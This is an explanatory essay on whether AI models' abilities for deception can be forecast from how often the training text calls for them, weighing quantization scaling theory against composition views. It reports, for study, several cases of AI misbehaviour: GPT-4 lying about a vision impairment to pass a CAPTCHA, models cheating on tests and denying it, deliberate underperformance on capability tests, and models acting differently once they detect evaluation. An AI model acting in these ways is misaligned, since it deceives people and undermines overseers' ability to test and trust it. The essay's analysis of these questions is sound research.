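# Whether the abilities behind AI deception are learned in order of their frequency in training text

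## The three abilities and the question about them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can deceive people. Deceiving someone on purpose draws on three more general abilities. The deceiver must track what the other person believes (theory of mind), know something about its own position (situational awareness), and convey something false that will produce the belief it wants (strategic misrepresentation). Models develop these abilities during training, most of it on a very large body of text, without programmers writing them in. Developers usually learn that a model has them by testing it afterwards.

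One theory of how models improve implies that developers could learn this sooner. It holds that a model acquires separate skills one after another, starting with those it needs most often. If the three abilities were skills of that kind, developers could estimate when a model will acquire each one by counting how often the training text requires it.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to predict what follows a stretch of text. It predicts one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes several stages in making such a model, two of which matter here: pretraining and post-training.

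During pretraining, the network learns from a pretraining corpus of text that developers have gathered from across the internet, filtered and cleared of duplicates. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet contains about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and the corpora in use already approach that size. Developers don't specify beliefs, lies or tests anywhere in the procedure. If a model learns to follow who knows what in a story, it is probably because this helped it predict the story's next words.

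Loss is the measure of how badly the predictions go. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens it is the average:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given all the tokens before it)

A model's loss on a token depends on the probability it gave the true token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain. Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, an ability that cuts the loss by 2 on only one token in 100,000 lowers the average by 0.00002. Nobody would notice a drop that small on a training curve, even if the ability were the one safety researchers most wanted to know about.

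Average loss is also the measure researchers forecast best. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's average loss from its parameter count, its data or the computation used to train it. Using ten times as much computation improves performance by a predictable amount. According to Bengio and colleagues, this has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though it is an observed pattern and could break down at untested scales. Single abilities are harder to predict. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, and researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a model ten times larger before training it, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

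Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on worked examples, on data about which answers people prefer, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward. A growing share of recent progress comes from post-training. This complicates any forecast based only on the pretraining corpus, because an ability that a model first acquires through reinforcement learning would not show up in a count of that corpus.

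### What the three abilities are

Theory of mind is the ability to track what other agents know, believe and want. Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, and while she is out her brother moves them to a shelf. Someone with a theory of mind expects Anna to look in the drawer. Psychologists use stories like this one in false belief tasks.

Situational awareness is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as that it is a language model or that the current conversation may be a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize a possible test "evaluation awareness". Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example from OpenAI's o3. When given tasks that made no sense, o3 wrote in its reasoning that they might be meant to test whether it would mark work as complete without doing it. The evaluation was in fact testing this.

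Strategic misrepresentation is conveying something false to give another agent a belief that serves a goal. GPT-4 did this when it told a human that it had a vision impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

A model can make a false statement without deceiving strategically. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that assures a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence, it may have the facts but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The sentence is the same in each case, but only a model with such an objective deceives strategically. Shi and colleagues call a case strategic only if there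 is evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the person as a way to advance that objective, and that it selected its output for that reason. They do not require evidence of consciousness, and neither do the definitions above.

### The seller and the buyer

A man selling a boat knows that its hull has rotted below the waterline. He also knows that the buyer has only seen the boat afloat and has not inspected it. When the buyer asks what condition it is in, the seller answers, "I took it out every weekend last summer, and it never gave me any trouble." This is true, but the buyer concludes from it that the hull is sound and pays the full price.

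To do this, the seller had to understand that the buyer's beliefs differed from his own. He knew about the rot, the buyer did not, and the buyer would rely on whatever he was told. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a more general point that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner made in 1983. A deceiver must already understand that people can hold wrong beliefs, because his plan depends on another person holding one.

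The seller also had to understand his own position. He was the owner, so the buyer would treat his word as evidence. But a surveyor might still inspect the hull before the sale, and a court might hold him liable for an outright lie. He had to use all this to choose what to say. Saying "The hull is solid" would have deceived the buyer, but it could have been used against him later. Silence might have made the buyer suspicious. The remark about last summer misled the buyer, and the seller could repeat it to a judge. Shi and colleagues distinguish the same three means of deceiving: fabrication, omission, and pragmatic distortion, their term for true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. They surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception in language models. All of them tested fabrication, but only three touched on pragmatic distortion, the method the seller used.

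The attempt fails in a recognisably different way depending on which ability is missing. A seller who cannot separate what the buyer knows from what he knows himself assumes the buyer also knows about the rot, and starts haggling over it. One who misjudges his situation tells his story in front of the surveyor. One who understands both but chooses his words badly brings up the hull himself. A seller who has never noticed the rot may say the same sentence about last summer without meaning to deceive anyone.

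Shi and colleagues name theory of mind and situational awareness as requirements for strategic deception, and add goal-directed behaviour, since the seller must want the sale. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists nine abilities, including long-term planning, persuasion and tool use, under the headings of perceiving, planning and performing. Two careful analyses produced lists of such different lengths, which is a reason for caution. Both describe what deception involves, and the number of steps in a description need not match the number of mechanisms inside a network. But on either list, strategic misrepresentation uses the other two abilities, so it is awkward to rank it as a separate ability alongside them.

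### Competence and propensity

An honest seller could have told the buyer the same story but chose not to. Competence is what a model can do when someone asks it to or gives it a reason, while propensity is what it tends to do unprompted.

A small experiment from November 2026 shows that how often a model does something can change while its ability to do it stays the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took the illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence at the top of the instructions said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the experiment was a couple of days' work on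 a single environment, and peralice chose the sentence because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The effect is not general across models either. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its performance on OpenAI's safety tests. Still, one added sentence cannot have removed Fable 5.2's ability to take the shortcut, only changed how often the model took it.

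The theory that skills arrive in order of frequency is about competence. A pretraining corpus contains many liars, from swindlers in novels to evasive witnesses in court transcripts, and a model that predicts a swindler's next line well has acquired some competence at lying, however it later behaves as an assistant. Post-training then shapes much of the model's propensity to lie. A model that lies skilfully must therefore have the competence, but one that never lies may either lack it or not use it. Even a direct test of competence can mislead, because in some experiments models scored lower than usual on ability tests after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions.

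### The question and the three views

The use frequency of a skill is the fraction of corpus tokens that a model predicts better if it has that skill. With this term the question can be put precisely:

1. Does each of the three abilities have a use frequency? It does only if there is something definite that a model can have or lack.
2. Does that frequency set the ability's onset, the point in training or scale at which a model first passes a set score?
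3. Can anyone measure the frequency before training the model?

An ability's use frequency could determine when the ability emerges and still be impossible to measure. A simple program can count the closing brackets in a corpus, but not the places where remembering a character's false belief helps a reader predict the text. For situational awareness, it is not even obvious what to count, since most human writing has nothing to do with language models.

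If the answer is yes throughout, developers could forecast the scale at which to start looking for skilled deception before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. They might also be able to postpone it by removing some of the text that calls for it, much as researchers have already filtered training data to keep models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. If the answer is no at any point, developers lose this early warning and can only test models that already exist. Those tests are becoming less dependable because of one of the abilities at issue here. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use.

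The evidence so far does not settle whether frequency determines the order in which these abilities are learned. In experiments, GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while the older GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) failed even in simple scenarios. *Understanding Large Language Models* leaves open whether the improvement came from larger models, from memorising parts of larger datasets, or from newer methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The frequency theory can explain the improvement if size was responsible, because it holds that larger models learn rarer skills. But skill frequencies in the pretraining text would not have predicted an improvement caused by reinforcement learning.

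Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) first stated the frequency view in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which holds that a model's knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, and that the model learns them in order, starting with those used most often. On the composition view, the three abilities work only when many other abilities work together, so when they appear depends on those other abilities, not on their own frequency. The most sceptical view is that a network's abilities do not divide into discrete units, so there would be no units to rank.

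All three views have to fit the fact that models already show the abilities to some degree. Language models do well on many benchmarks for theory of mind, though researchers dispute how robust the results are. Situational awareness has grown quickly. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues, whose tests Shi and colleagues summarise, found no worrying level of it in the leading models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour. By November, Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked an internal awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives these figures and objects that the company provides almost no indication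 of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

As for misrepresentation, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A denial may be mere habit, like the sentence about the supplement. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, in ways that hid what the code really did. That is harder to attribute to habit, but it does not prove that the model meant to mislead.

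The open questions are how models acquired these abilities and whether anyone can forecast stronger forms of them. With stronger forms, a model could keep a false account consistent for weeks while telling it to several people who compare notes, or recognize a test even after its designers had removed every clue they could find.

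## The view that skills are learned in order of frequency

When developers scale up a language model, its average loss falls smoothly, but individual abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues proposed the theory of quanta to explain both. In their account, each quantum lowers the loss only on the tokens that require it. There are so many quanta, and each affects so little of the text, that the separate drops blend into a smooth curve. A test of a single ability may still show a jump that isn't visible in the average.

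Because every well-trained network learns the quanta in the same order, a larger model gets further through that order. To derive a scaling law, the theory also assumes that how often quanta are used follows a power law, with a few extremely common and very many rare. Word frequencies follow a power law too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that researchers have often suggested that scaling laws get their shape from power laws in the data.

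### From use frequencies to a scaling law

Number the quanta from the most to the least used, and let pₖ be the use frequency of the quantum at rank k. The power law is then

pₖ = A × k^−(α+1)

where A is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to one, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly they fall. If α is 0.34, the thousandth quantum is about 10,000 times rarer than the first.

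Suppose that the loss on a token is *b* if the model lacks the quantum it calls for and *a* if the model has it. A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays the extra loss, *b* − *a*, on every token that calls for a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later quanta gives

L(n) = L∞ + C × n^−α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain if the model had learned everything, and C is the constant (*b* − *a*) × A/α. With α at 0.34, each doubling of the number of quanta removes about a fifth of the loss above L∞.

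If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c, then a model with N parameters has room for n = N/c quanta. Its excess loss is therefore proportional to N^−α.

For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model has to meet a quantum a certain number of times, τ, before it learns it. A corpus of D tokens contains D × pₖ uses of quantum k, so the last quantum that the model learns is the one for which

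D × pₙ = τ

Therefore n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^−(α/(α+1)). This exponent is smaller than the one for parameters because each new quantum is rarer than the last, so it takes more text to learn but no more parameters to store. Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for training steps if a quantum half as common takes twice as many steps to learn.

This derivation makes two simplifying assumptions that matter later, that each token depends on at most one quantum and that every quantum reduces loss by the same amount per use. Frequency alone sets the order only because of the second assumption. Without it, a rare skill that reduced loss a lot per use could be learned before a more common one that reduced it only a little. Michaud and colleagues also worked through cases in which the loss before or after learning depends on frequency, and the result was still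 a power law, in one case with a slowly changing correction.

### A data set whose skills are known in advance

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, a data set they designed around skills they had chosen. Each example is a string of zeros and ones in two parts. The first part has 500 positions, exactly one of which holds a 1, and the position of that 1 determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. The second part has 100 random bits. Each subtask has a fixed set of three positions among those 100, and the right answer is whether an odd or even number of the three bits are 1. The network has to learn the positions from examples. If they are 4, 19 and 88, a network that has found only 4 and 19 can do no better than guess, so learning only part of a skill helps little.

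The researchers set α to 0.4, which made the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and separately varied the size of the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and networks with more neurons or more data learned more subtasks. The loss averaged over all subtasks fell as a power law, even though the decline consisted of hundreds of separate drops. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns. A skill near the limit of what a network can hold might therefore appear in one training run but not another.

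The learning speeds did not quite match the theory. A subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, where the theory predicts ten. The average loss therefore fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The exponents for parameters and data were also off, depending on the choice of α. Michaud and colleagues suspect the data exponent was off because they recorded each network at its lowest test loss, before it had learned every subtask it could. When they included subtasks learned after that point, the number of subtasks learned grew with data about as the theory predicts.

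The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a smooth scaling law out of abrupt, ordered learning. The researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data, so the result does not establish whether learning from language works the same way.

### Looking for quanta in a small language model

Nobody has a list of the skills that language requires, so Michaud and colleagues tried to recover one from a trained model. They used Pythia-70m, the smallest of the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. It has 19 million parameters, not counting those that translate tokens into numbers and back.

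Their method compares gradients. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how much a tiny change in that parameter would change the loss for the token. If the model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens to which the model had given a probability of at least 90%, leaving out many that it could have predicted by copying an earlier phrase. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups by the similarity of their gradients.

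Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. One group consisted of places where the model had continued a numerical sequence, with various numbers as the correct tokens. Most groups contained predictions of a single token, usually made for a shared reason. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, the method found groups for "time" after "Once upon a", for the comma after an opening such as "A few moments later", and for the start of a quotation. Another group involved choosing the right noun when the story had already mentioned it.

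The sizes of the groups offered a rough check on the theory. The average loss of the Pythia models fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the use frequencies should fall as a power of rank with an exponent of 1.083. The group sizes gave 1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and when they applied the method to multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was 1.4, it returned about 1.1. The match is therefore weak evidence, because even an uncertainty of 0.2 makes the measurement compatible with any loss exponent α between 0.04 and 0.44.

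The method is also limited as evidence about deception because it covered only tokens that a very small model already predicted almost perfectly. The example skills involve punctuation, sequences and stock phrases. A skill that matters on one token in 100 million would almost never appear in a sample of 10,000.

Other work gives some support to the idea of an order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) connects the theory with the finding that language models learn the statistics of short word sequences before those of longer ones. Frequency could explain this order, because any particular long sequence is rarer than the shorter ones inside it. But longer sequences could also be learned later because they are harder to learn.

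### Forecasting when a model will learn one skill

If the theory is right, Michaud and colleagues write, "future capabilities could be forecasted if one could estimate the frequency" with which a skill would help prediction in the training corpus. If that frequency is p and a model learns a skill after encountering it τ times, the corpus must contain D = τ/p tokens for the model to learn the skill.

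Suppose that a skill helps on one token in 100 million and that a model needs 100,000 uses to learn it. Then

D = 10⁵ / 10⁻⁸ = 10¹³

or ten trillion tokens. That is roughly the estimated stock of high-quality text on the public internet, so a developer would expect the skill in a model trained on nearly all of it. If the skill helps on only one token in a billion, the model needs 100 trillion tokens, and pretraining on human text might never produce the skill at all.

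The predicted number of parameters depends less strongly on a skill's frequency. It grows in proportion to the skill's rank, which grows as (1/p)^(1/(α+1)). With α at 0.34, a skill ten times rarer needs 10^(1/1.34), or about 5.6, times as many parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer who also uses ten times as many tokens will need about 56 times as much computation.

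| True frequency of the skill | Tokens needed (τ = 100,000) | Parameters, relative to the forecast | Computation, relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 trillion | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 1 in 100 million (as forecast) | 10 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 trillion | 5.6 | 56 |

If no program can count how often a skill appears in training text, an estimate of its frequency could easily be ten times too high or too low. An error of that size is the difference between a model that developers could have trained years ago and one that they may never train.

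The other quantities are uncertain too. The figure of 100,000 uses for τ is only an illustration, and an error in τ changes the forecast for data as much as an equal error in frequency does. The value of α affects the forecast for parameters. With α at 0.34, a skill that helps on one token in 100 million is about the 360,000th in the order. With α at 0.083, the value for the Pythia models, it is about the 2.3 millionth, and a model would need more than six times as many parameters to hold every skill up to that one.

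Developers could get around some of this by calibrating. If they knew the use frequency of a skill and had seen it appear in models of a certain size, they could forecast a rarer skill from the ratio of the two frequencies, without knowing τ or c. But this works only if both skills take the same number of examples to learn and the same number of parameters to store. That may be reasonable for two facts about geography, but it is much less reasonable for putting a comma after "One day" and understanding what another person believes.

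### What theory of mind would have to be

Forecasting theory of mind in this way would require treating it as a single quantum. If the story of Anna's keys continues "Anna went straight to the", the next token counts as one use of the skill, because a model that follows only the keys will favour "shelf" and one that follows Anna's belief will favour "drawer".

The view has to claim that the same quantum also helps with very different texts, such as a detective novel in which the murderer does not know what the butler saw, or an email that explains a decision to a colleague who missed the meeting. A model would then acquire the ability for all of them at about the same point in training. Before that point, it would do no better on such tokens than a model with no notion of belief. The view also has to claim that the skill can form without waiting for other skills, although following Anna's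 belief plainly involves following who was in the room.

Michaud and colleagues also allow that an ability may depend on several quanta. It will still appear abruptly if those quanta are close together in the order of learning. If they are far apart, it will improve gradually as the model learns each one. A developer could then still forecast a passing score, but only from the frequency of the rarest quantum that the test requires. The frequency of "theory of mind" as a whole would be of little use.

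Uses are also hard to count. Many stories mention the drawer just before Anna returns, so a model can correctly predict "drawer" by repeating the place it last saw next to her name. If a simpler rule already predicts a token, understanding belief does not improve the prediction, and the token does not count towards the use frequency. The use frequency of theory of mind might therefore be far lower than the frequency of passages about people with mistaken beliefs, and it would depend on which simpler rules the model had already learned.

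### Whether the exponents match

The theory can be tested by measurement because the same α governs how loss scales with both parameters and data. If the excess loss falls with parameters with exponent α, the theory predicts that it falls with data with exponent α/(α+1), which is always smaller.

The best-known measurements come from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models in 2022 and fitted a formula now called the Chinchilla law. It describes the loss as a fixed minimum plus one term that shrinks as parameters increase and another that shrinks as data increases. Their exponents were 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for data. The data exponent was smaller than the parameter exponent, as the theory predicts, but the predicted value was 0.253. Michaud and colleagues cited this imperfect match as slightly favourable.

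Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of the measurements from a published figure and fitted the law again. They obtained exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, so the data exponent is now the larger one. Given the new parameter exponent, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.258, about five standard errors too low. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original numbers were off because the fitting program had stopped too early.

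This is the most direct evidence against the theory, but there are several replies to it. One comes from the toy experiment, multitask sparse parity. The skills there were separate and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency, yet the exponents were still far from what the formulas predicted. A mismatch can therefore occur even where the central idea is true. But the forecast for a single skill rests on the same formulas, so anyone who accepts this reply has less reason to trust that forecast.

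Fitted exponents are also less certain than they look. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs, including the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, and searched for alternative versions of the Chinchilla law that matched the measurements at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest computation in the data, equally good fits gave estimates of the computation needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. This uncertainty weakens the case against the theory as much as it weakens any case for it that rests on a good match.

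The best-supported reply is that the Chinchilla law has the wrong form. It adds separate terms for parameters and data, which implies that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. But if both parameters and data limit the number of quanta, a small model with no room for more quanta should gain little from extra text. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found an interaction of this kind. They raised the sum of the two terms to an adjustable power, which typically cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 on their two main sets of training runs.

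In a law of this form, the exponent for each resource is the product of an inner and an outer exponent. From the values that Videau and colleagues report, one can work out whether the relation holds:

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data, predicted by the theory | Exponent for data, as fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's original | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
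| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's own runs | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The relation nearly holds for the runs Meta did for the study but fails for Farseer, a larger set of runs from another group. The Farseer fit also put the minimum loss at almost zero. Videau and colleagues do not take that value literally, because the runs are too small to distinguish a fixed minimum from a slowly shrinking term. This also makes the fit's exponents less reliable. On Hoffmann's measurements, however, the new law predicted only about as well as the old one, so the form of the law probably does not explain the whole mismatch there.

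The theory can also be tested on how developers should divide a computing budget between model size and training text. To keep a model's capacity and its training text in balance, the text must grow as N^(1+α), so doubling the parameters requires more than doubling the tokens. Hoffmann's team concluded that the tokens should exactly double, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that advice robust. If α is 0.34, the theory implies 2.5 times the tokens, which clearly conflicts with that advice. If α is as low as 0.083, it implies 2.1 times, which would be hard to distinguish from two. Much of the dispute about exponents therefore depends on the true value of α, and the published values differ by a factor of four.

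### A law for limited data

In 2026 Michaud derived from the theory a single law for parameters and data together:

L(N, D) = L∞ + (F/N + G/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

where F and G are constants to fit. It has four adjustable numbers against the Chinchilla law's five, because one α has to serve for both resources. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested it in a setting where text is scarce and computation is not. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million different tokens, going through the same text many times.

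The law derived from quanta fitted these 20 results well, with a typical error of 0.0125 in the loss, against 0.0265 for the Chinchilla law. It also did better when the researchers fitted both laws to the smaller corpora and predicted the results for the largest one, with an error of 0.0150 against 0.0311. It did better on another group's measurements too. The experiment also showed directly that additional text helped larger models more, an effect the Chinchilla law does not capture.

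Xu and colleagues then improved on it with their own law, SoftQ, which has one more adjustable number. This number sets how sharply a model passes from being limited by its size to being limited by the amount of training text. The error fell to 0.0080, and to 0.0060 on the largest corpus. SoftQ keeps the relation between the two exponents, so its success supports that part of the theory, but it departs from the simple picture in which a model fills up with quanta of equal size.

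This is the theory's best quantitative result, but it comes from models that are tiny by current standards. It also supports the theory's arithmetic more than its central claim. The law follows from a limit that parameters and data jointly impose on some quantity, which need not be the number of separate skills. Xu and colleagues mention that William Merrill and colleagues arrived at the same scaling properties from a different theory, about what networks of a given size can express. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from measurable statistics of the text, such as how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. It does this without assuming quanta or estimating the exponent from the curve it is meant to explain.

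### What counts as a quantum

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module" that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or corresponds to some other basic skill, but they give no test for indivisibility. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that researchers can find quanta only after training a model, and that the quanta they find often do not correspond to a skill anyone can interpret. This is a serious problem for a forecast, because no model has yet learned the skill being forecast.

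Gradient clustering offers a partial answer by replacing the definition with a procedure that assigns two tokens to the same quantum if their gradients are similar enough. But someone has to decide how similar is enough. Michaud and colleagues chose 400 groups for their examples, tried many other numbers, and say there was no way to know the right one beforehand. Crossing experiments let biologists count genes without choosing the number themselves, so they could work productively with genes long before they knew what genes were made of. A defender of quanta can cite this as a precedent, but nobody has yet found an equivalent way to count quanta.

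The loose definition makes the theory hard to refute. If the loss on a token drops suddenly as models grow, one can say that the token depends on a single quantum, and if it declines gradually, as it does for most tokens, that it depends on many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this way of sorting tokens presupposes the theory, that some sudden drops may be noise, and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also write that the exponents measured in other studies are "too messy to definitively support or contradict our model". A failed prediction about exponents has not settled the matter either, since even the toy data did not fit the formulas.

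A narrower claim would be easier to refute. For example, before a model is trained, someone could publish how often a particular skill is used in the training text and predict how many tokens the model will need to learn it. For theory of mind, they would first have to decide whether knowing where Anna will look for her keys is the same skill as knowing what her brother thinks she believes. If the two are separate quanta, the second is presumably used much less often, and a forecast based on their combined frequency would predict that the model learns the second skill earlier than it actually does.

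## The view that these abilities are compositions

A model can hardly work out what Anna's brother thinks she believes unless it can work out what someone believes. The harder skill includes the easier one, so its timing depends on when the model learns the easier one, and perhaps only slightly on how often training text requires the harder one. The composition view applies this reasoning to all three abilities behind deception. In this view, a component ability is one that a task needs as a part, and a composite ability works only when several components work together.

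The man selling the boat had to keep track of what the buyer had seen, infer what the buyer would conclude from a remark, foresee what a surveyor or a court might do, and phrase a true sentence so that it misled. Each of these skills also helps a model predict text in which nobody deceives anyone. News reports describe who knew what and when, conversations depend on what people infer from remarks, and contracts cover what might go wrong. A model could learn all the components from honest text and need very little more to combine them. If developers removed every instance of deception from the corpus, the use frequency of deception would fall to zero, but its components would remain about as common as before. A forecast based on that frequency would then imply that the model will never learn to deceive, which could be badly wrong.

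This argument holds only if a model can combine skills that it has never seen combined, and if combining them takes little training once it has learned them separately.

### When a task needs every part

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, watched a composite ability appear in diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise from random pixels. They trained the models on drawings of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set included four of the eight combinations, enough to show each property changing, and the researchers then asked the models to draw the other four.

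By the fourth pass through the data, the models drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but they drew almost everything in red, the most common colour, until the tenth pass. Around the twentieth pass, they began to draw blue in combinations that differed from a training picture in only one property. The small blue triangle, which differed in two properties, appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth pass.

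A simple calculation shows why a composite ability might appear so abruptly. Suppose that it has n components, and that at each step of training the model learns each missing component with probability p. After t steps, the probability that it still lacks a particular component is (1 − p)^t. If the components are independent and the model never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them is

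P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The second and third columns of this table apply the formula with p = 0.01. In the last column, one of the five components is ten times harder to acquire.

| Training steps | One component | Five components | Five components, one with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 21% |
| 500 | 99% | 97% | 38% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
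| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

After 100 steps the model probably has any given component, but it has only a one in ten chance of having all five. Over the next 200 steps, the chance of having each component rises by half, while the chance of having all five rises almost eightfold. Someone who tested only the composite ability would see it appear abruptly, even though its components improved gradually on average.

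The number of components makes surprisingly little difference. With p = 0.01 for each component, the model has an even chance of having a single component after about 70 steps, all five of five after about 200, and all ten of ten after about 270. Each further doubling adds only about 70 steps. One analysis of deception lists three requirements and another lists nine, but this only moves the even chance from about 160 steps to about 260.

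One slow component delays the composite ability much more. If a model has a 0.01 chance per step of learning each of four components and a 0.001 chance of learning the fifth, it takes about 700 steps to reach an even chance of having all five. By then it almost certainly has the first four, so its chance of having the composite ability is almost the same as its chance of having the slow component. In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, the slow component was colour. As with an ability that depends on several quanta, a forecaster would have to count uses of the rarest component.

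Even that works only if the rarest component is also the slowest to learn, because p depends on difficulty as well as frequency. When Okawa and colleagues varied the number of certain kinds of pictures in the training data, the models learned to change an object's colour after about ten examples of a large blue circle. They learned to change its shape only once the number of large red triangles passed a distinct threshold. The researchers suggest that developers could use such thresholds to keep a model from learning something harmful, since a filter that misses a few examples might be good enough. For a composite ability, however, the filter would have to make one of the components rare, and the components of deception are useful for almost everything else.

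The experiment gives the formula only modest support. The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right, so some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. When they added progress on the three properties instead, the same training run looked smooth. Multiplying is a reasonable way to score an ability that fails if any part fails, and the boat seller's plan nearly fits that description. But a clumsy lie sometimes works on a trusting listener, so tests of deception may show more gradual progress than the formula predicts.

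### Combinations that the corpus does not contain

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) address the premise that models can combine skills they have never seen together. They treat language as a very large collection of passages, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a passage takes k skills, which they assume are drawn at random from the list of all skills. If a passage says that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, a reader has to work out who "they" refers to, understand "because", and know that demonstrations can turn violent. Other passages with an ambiguous pronoun need quite different knowledge, which makes random mixing plausible.

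The theory measures competence with multiple-choice questions about the passages. It assumes that a model's errors on these questions closely track its excess loss. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. Because skills are mixed at random, any sizeable set of passages involves a wide range of skills, so the mistakes can be heavily concentrated on only a small share of the skills. The model must therefore be reasonably competent at most skills.

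If the passages are joined in pairs, each pair involves twice as many skills. The model fails on a pair if it makes a mistake in either half, so it fails on up to 20% of pairs. A larger model that makes mistakes on only 5% of passages fails on at most 10% of pairs. The argument about single skills then applies to pairs of skills, so the larger model is at least as competent on most pairs of skills as the theory guaranteed the smaller one to be on most single skills.

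With the original Chinchilla exponents, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data has about half the excess loss, because 10^0.28 is about 1.9. Each tenfold increase in both therefore doubles the number of skills a model can combine, from one to two, then four, then eight, and takes about 100 times as much computation. The increase needed depends heavily on the exponents. With the parameter exponent of 0.13 that Videau and colleagues' law gives for the Farseer runs, halving the excess loss would take about 200 times the parameters.

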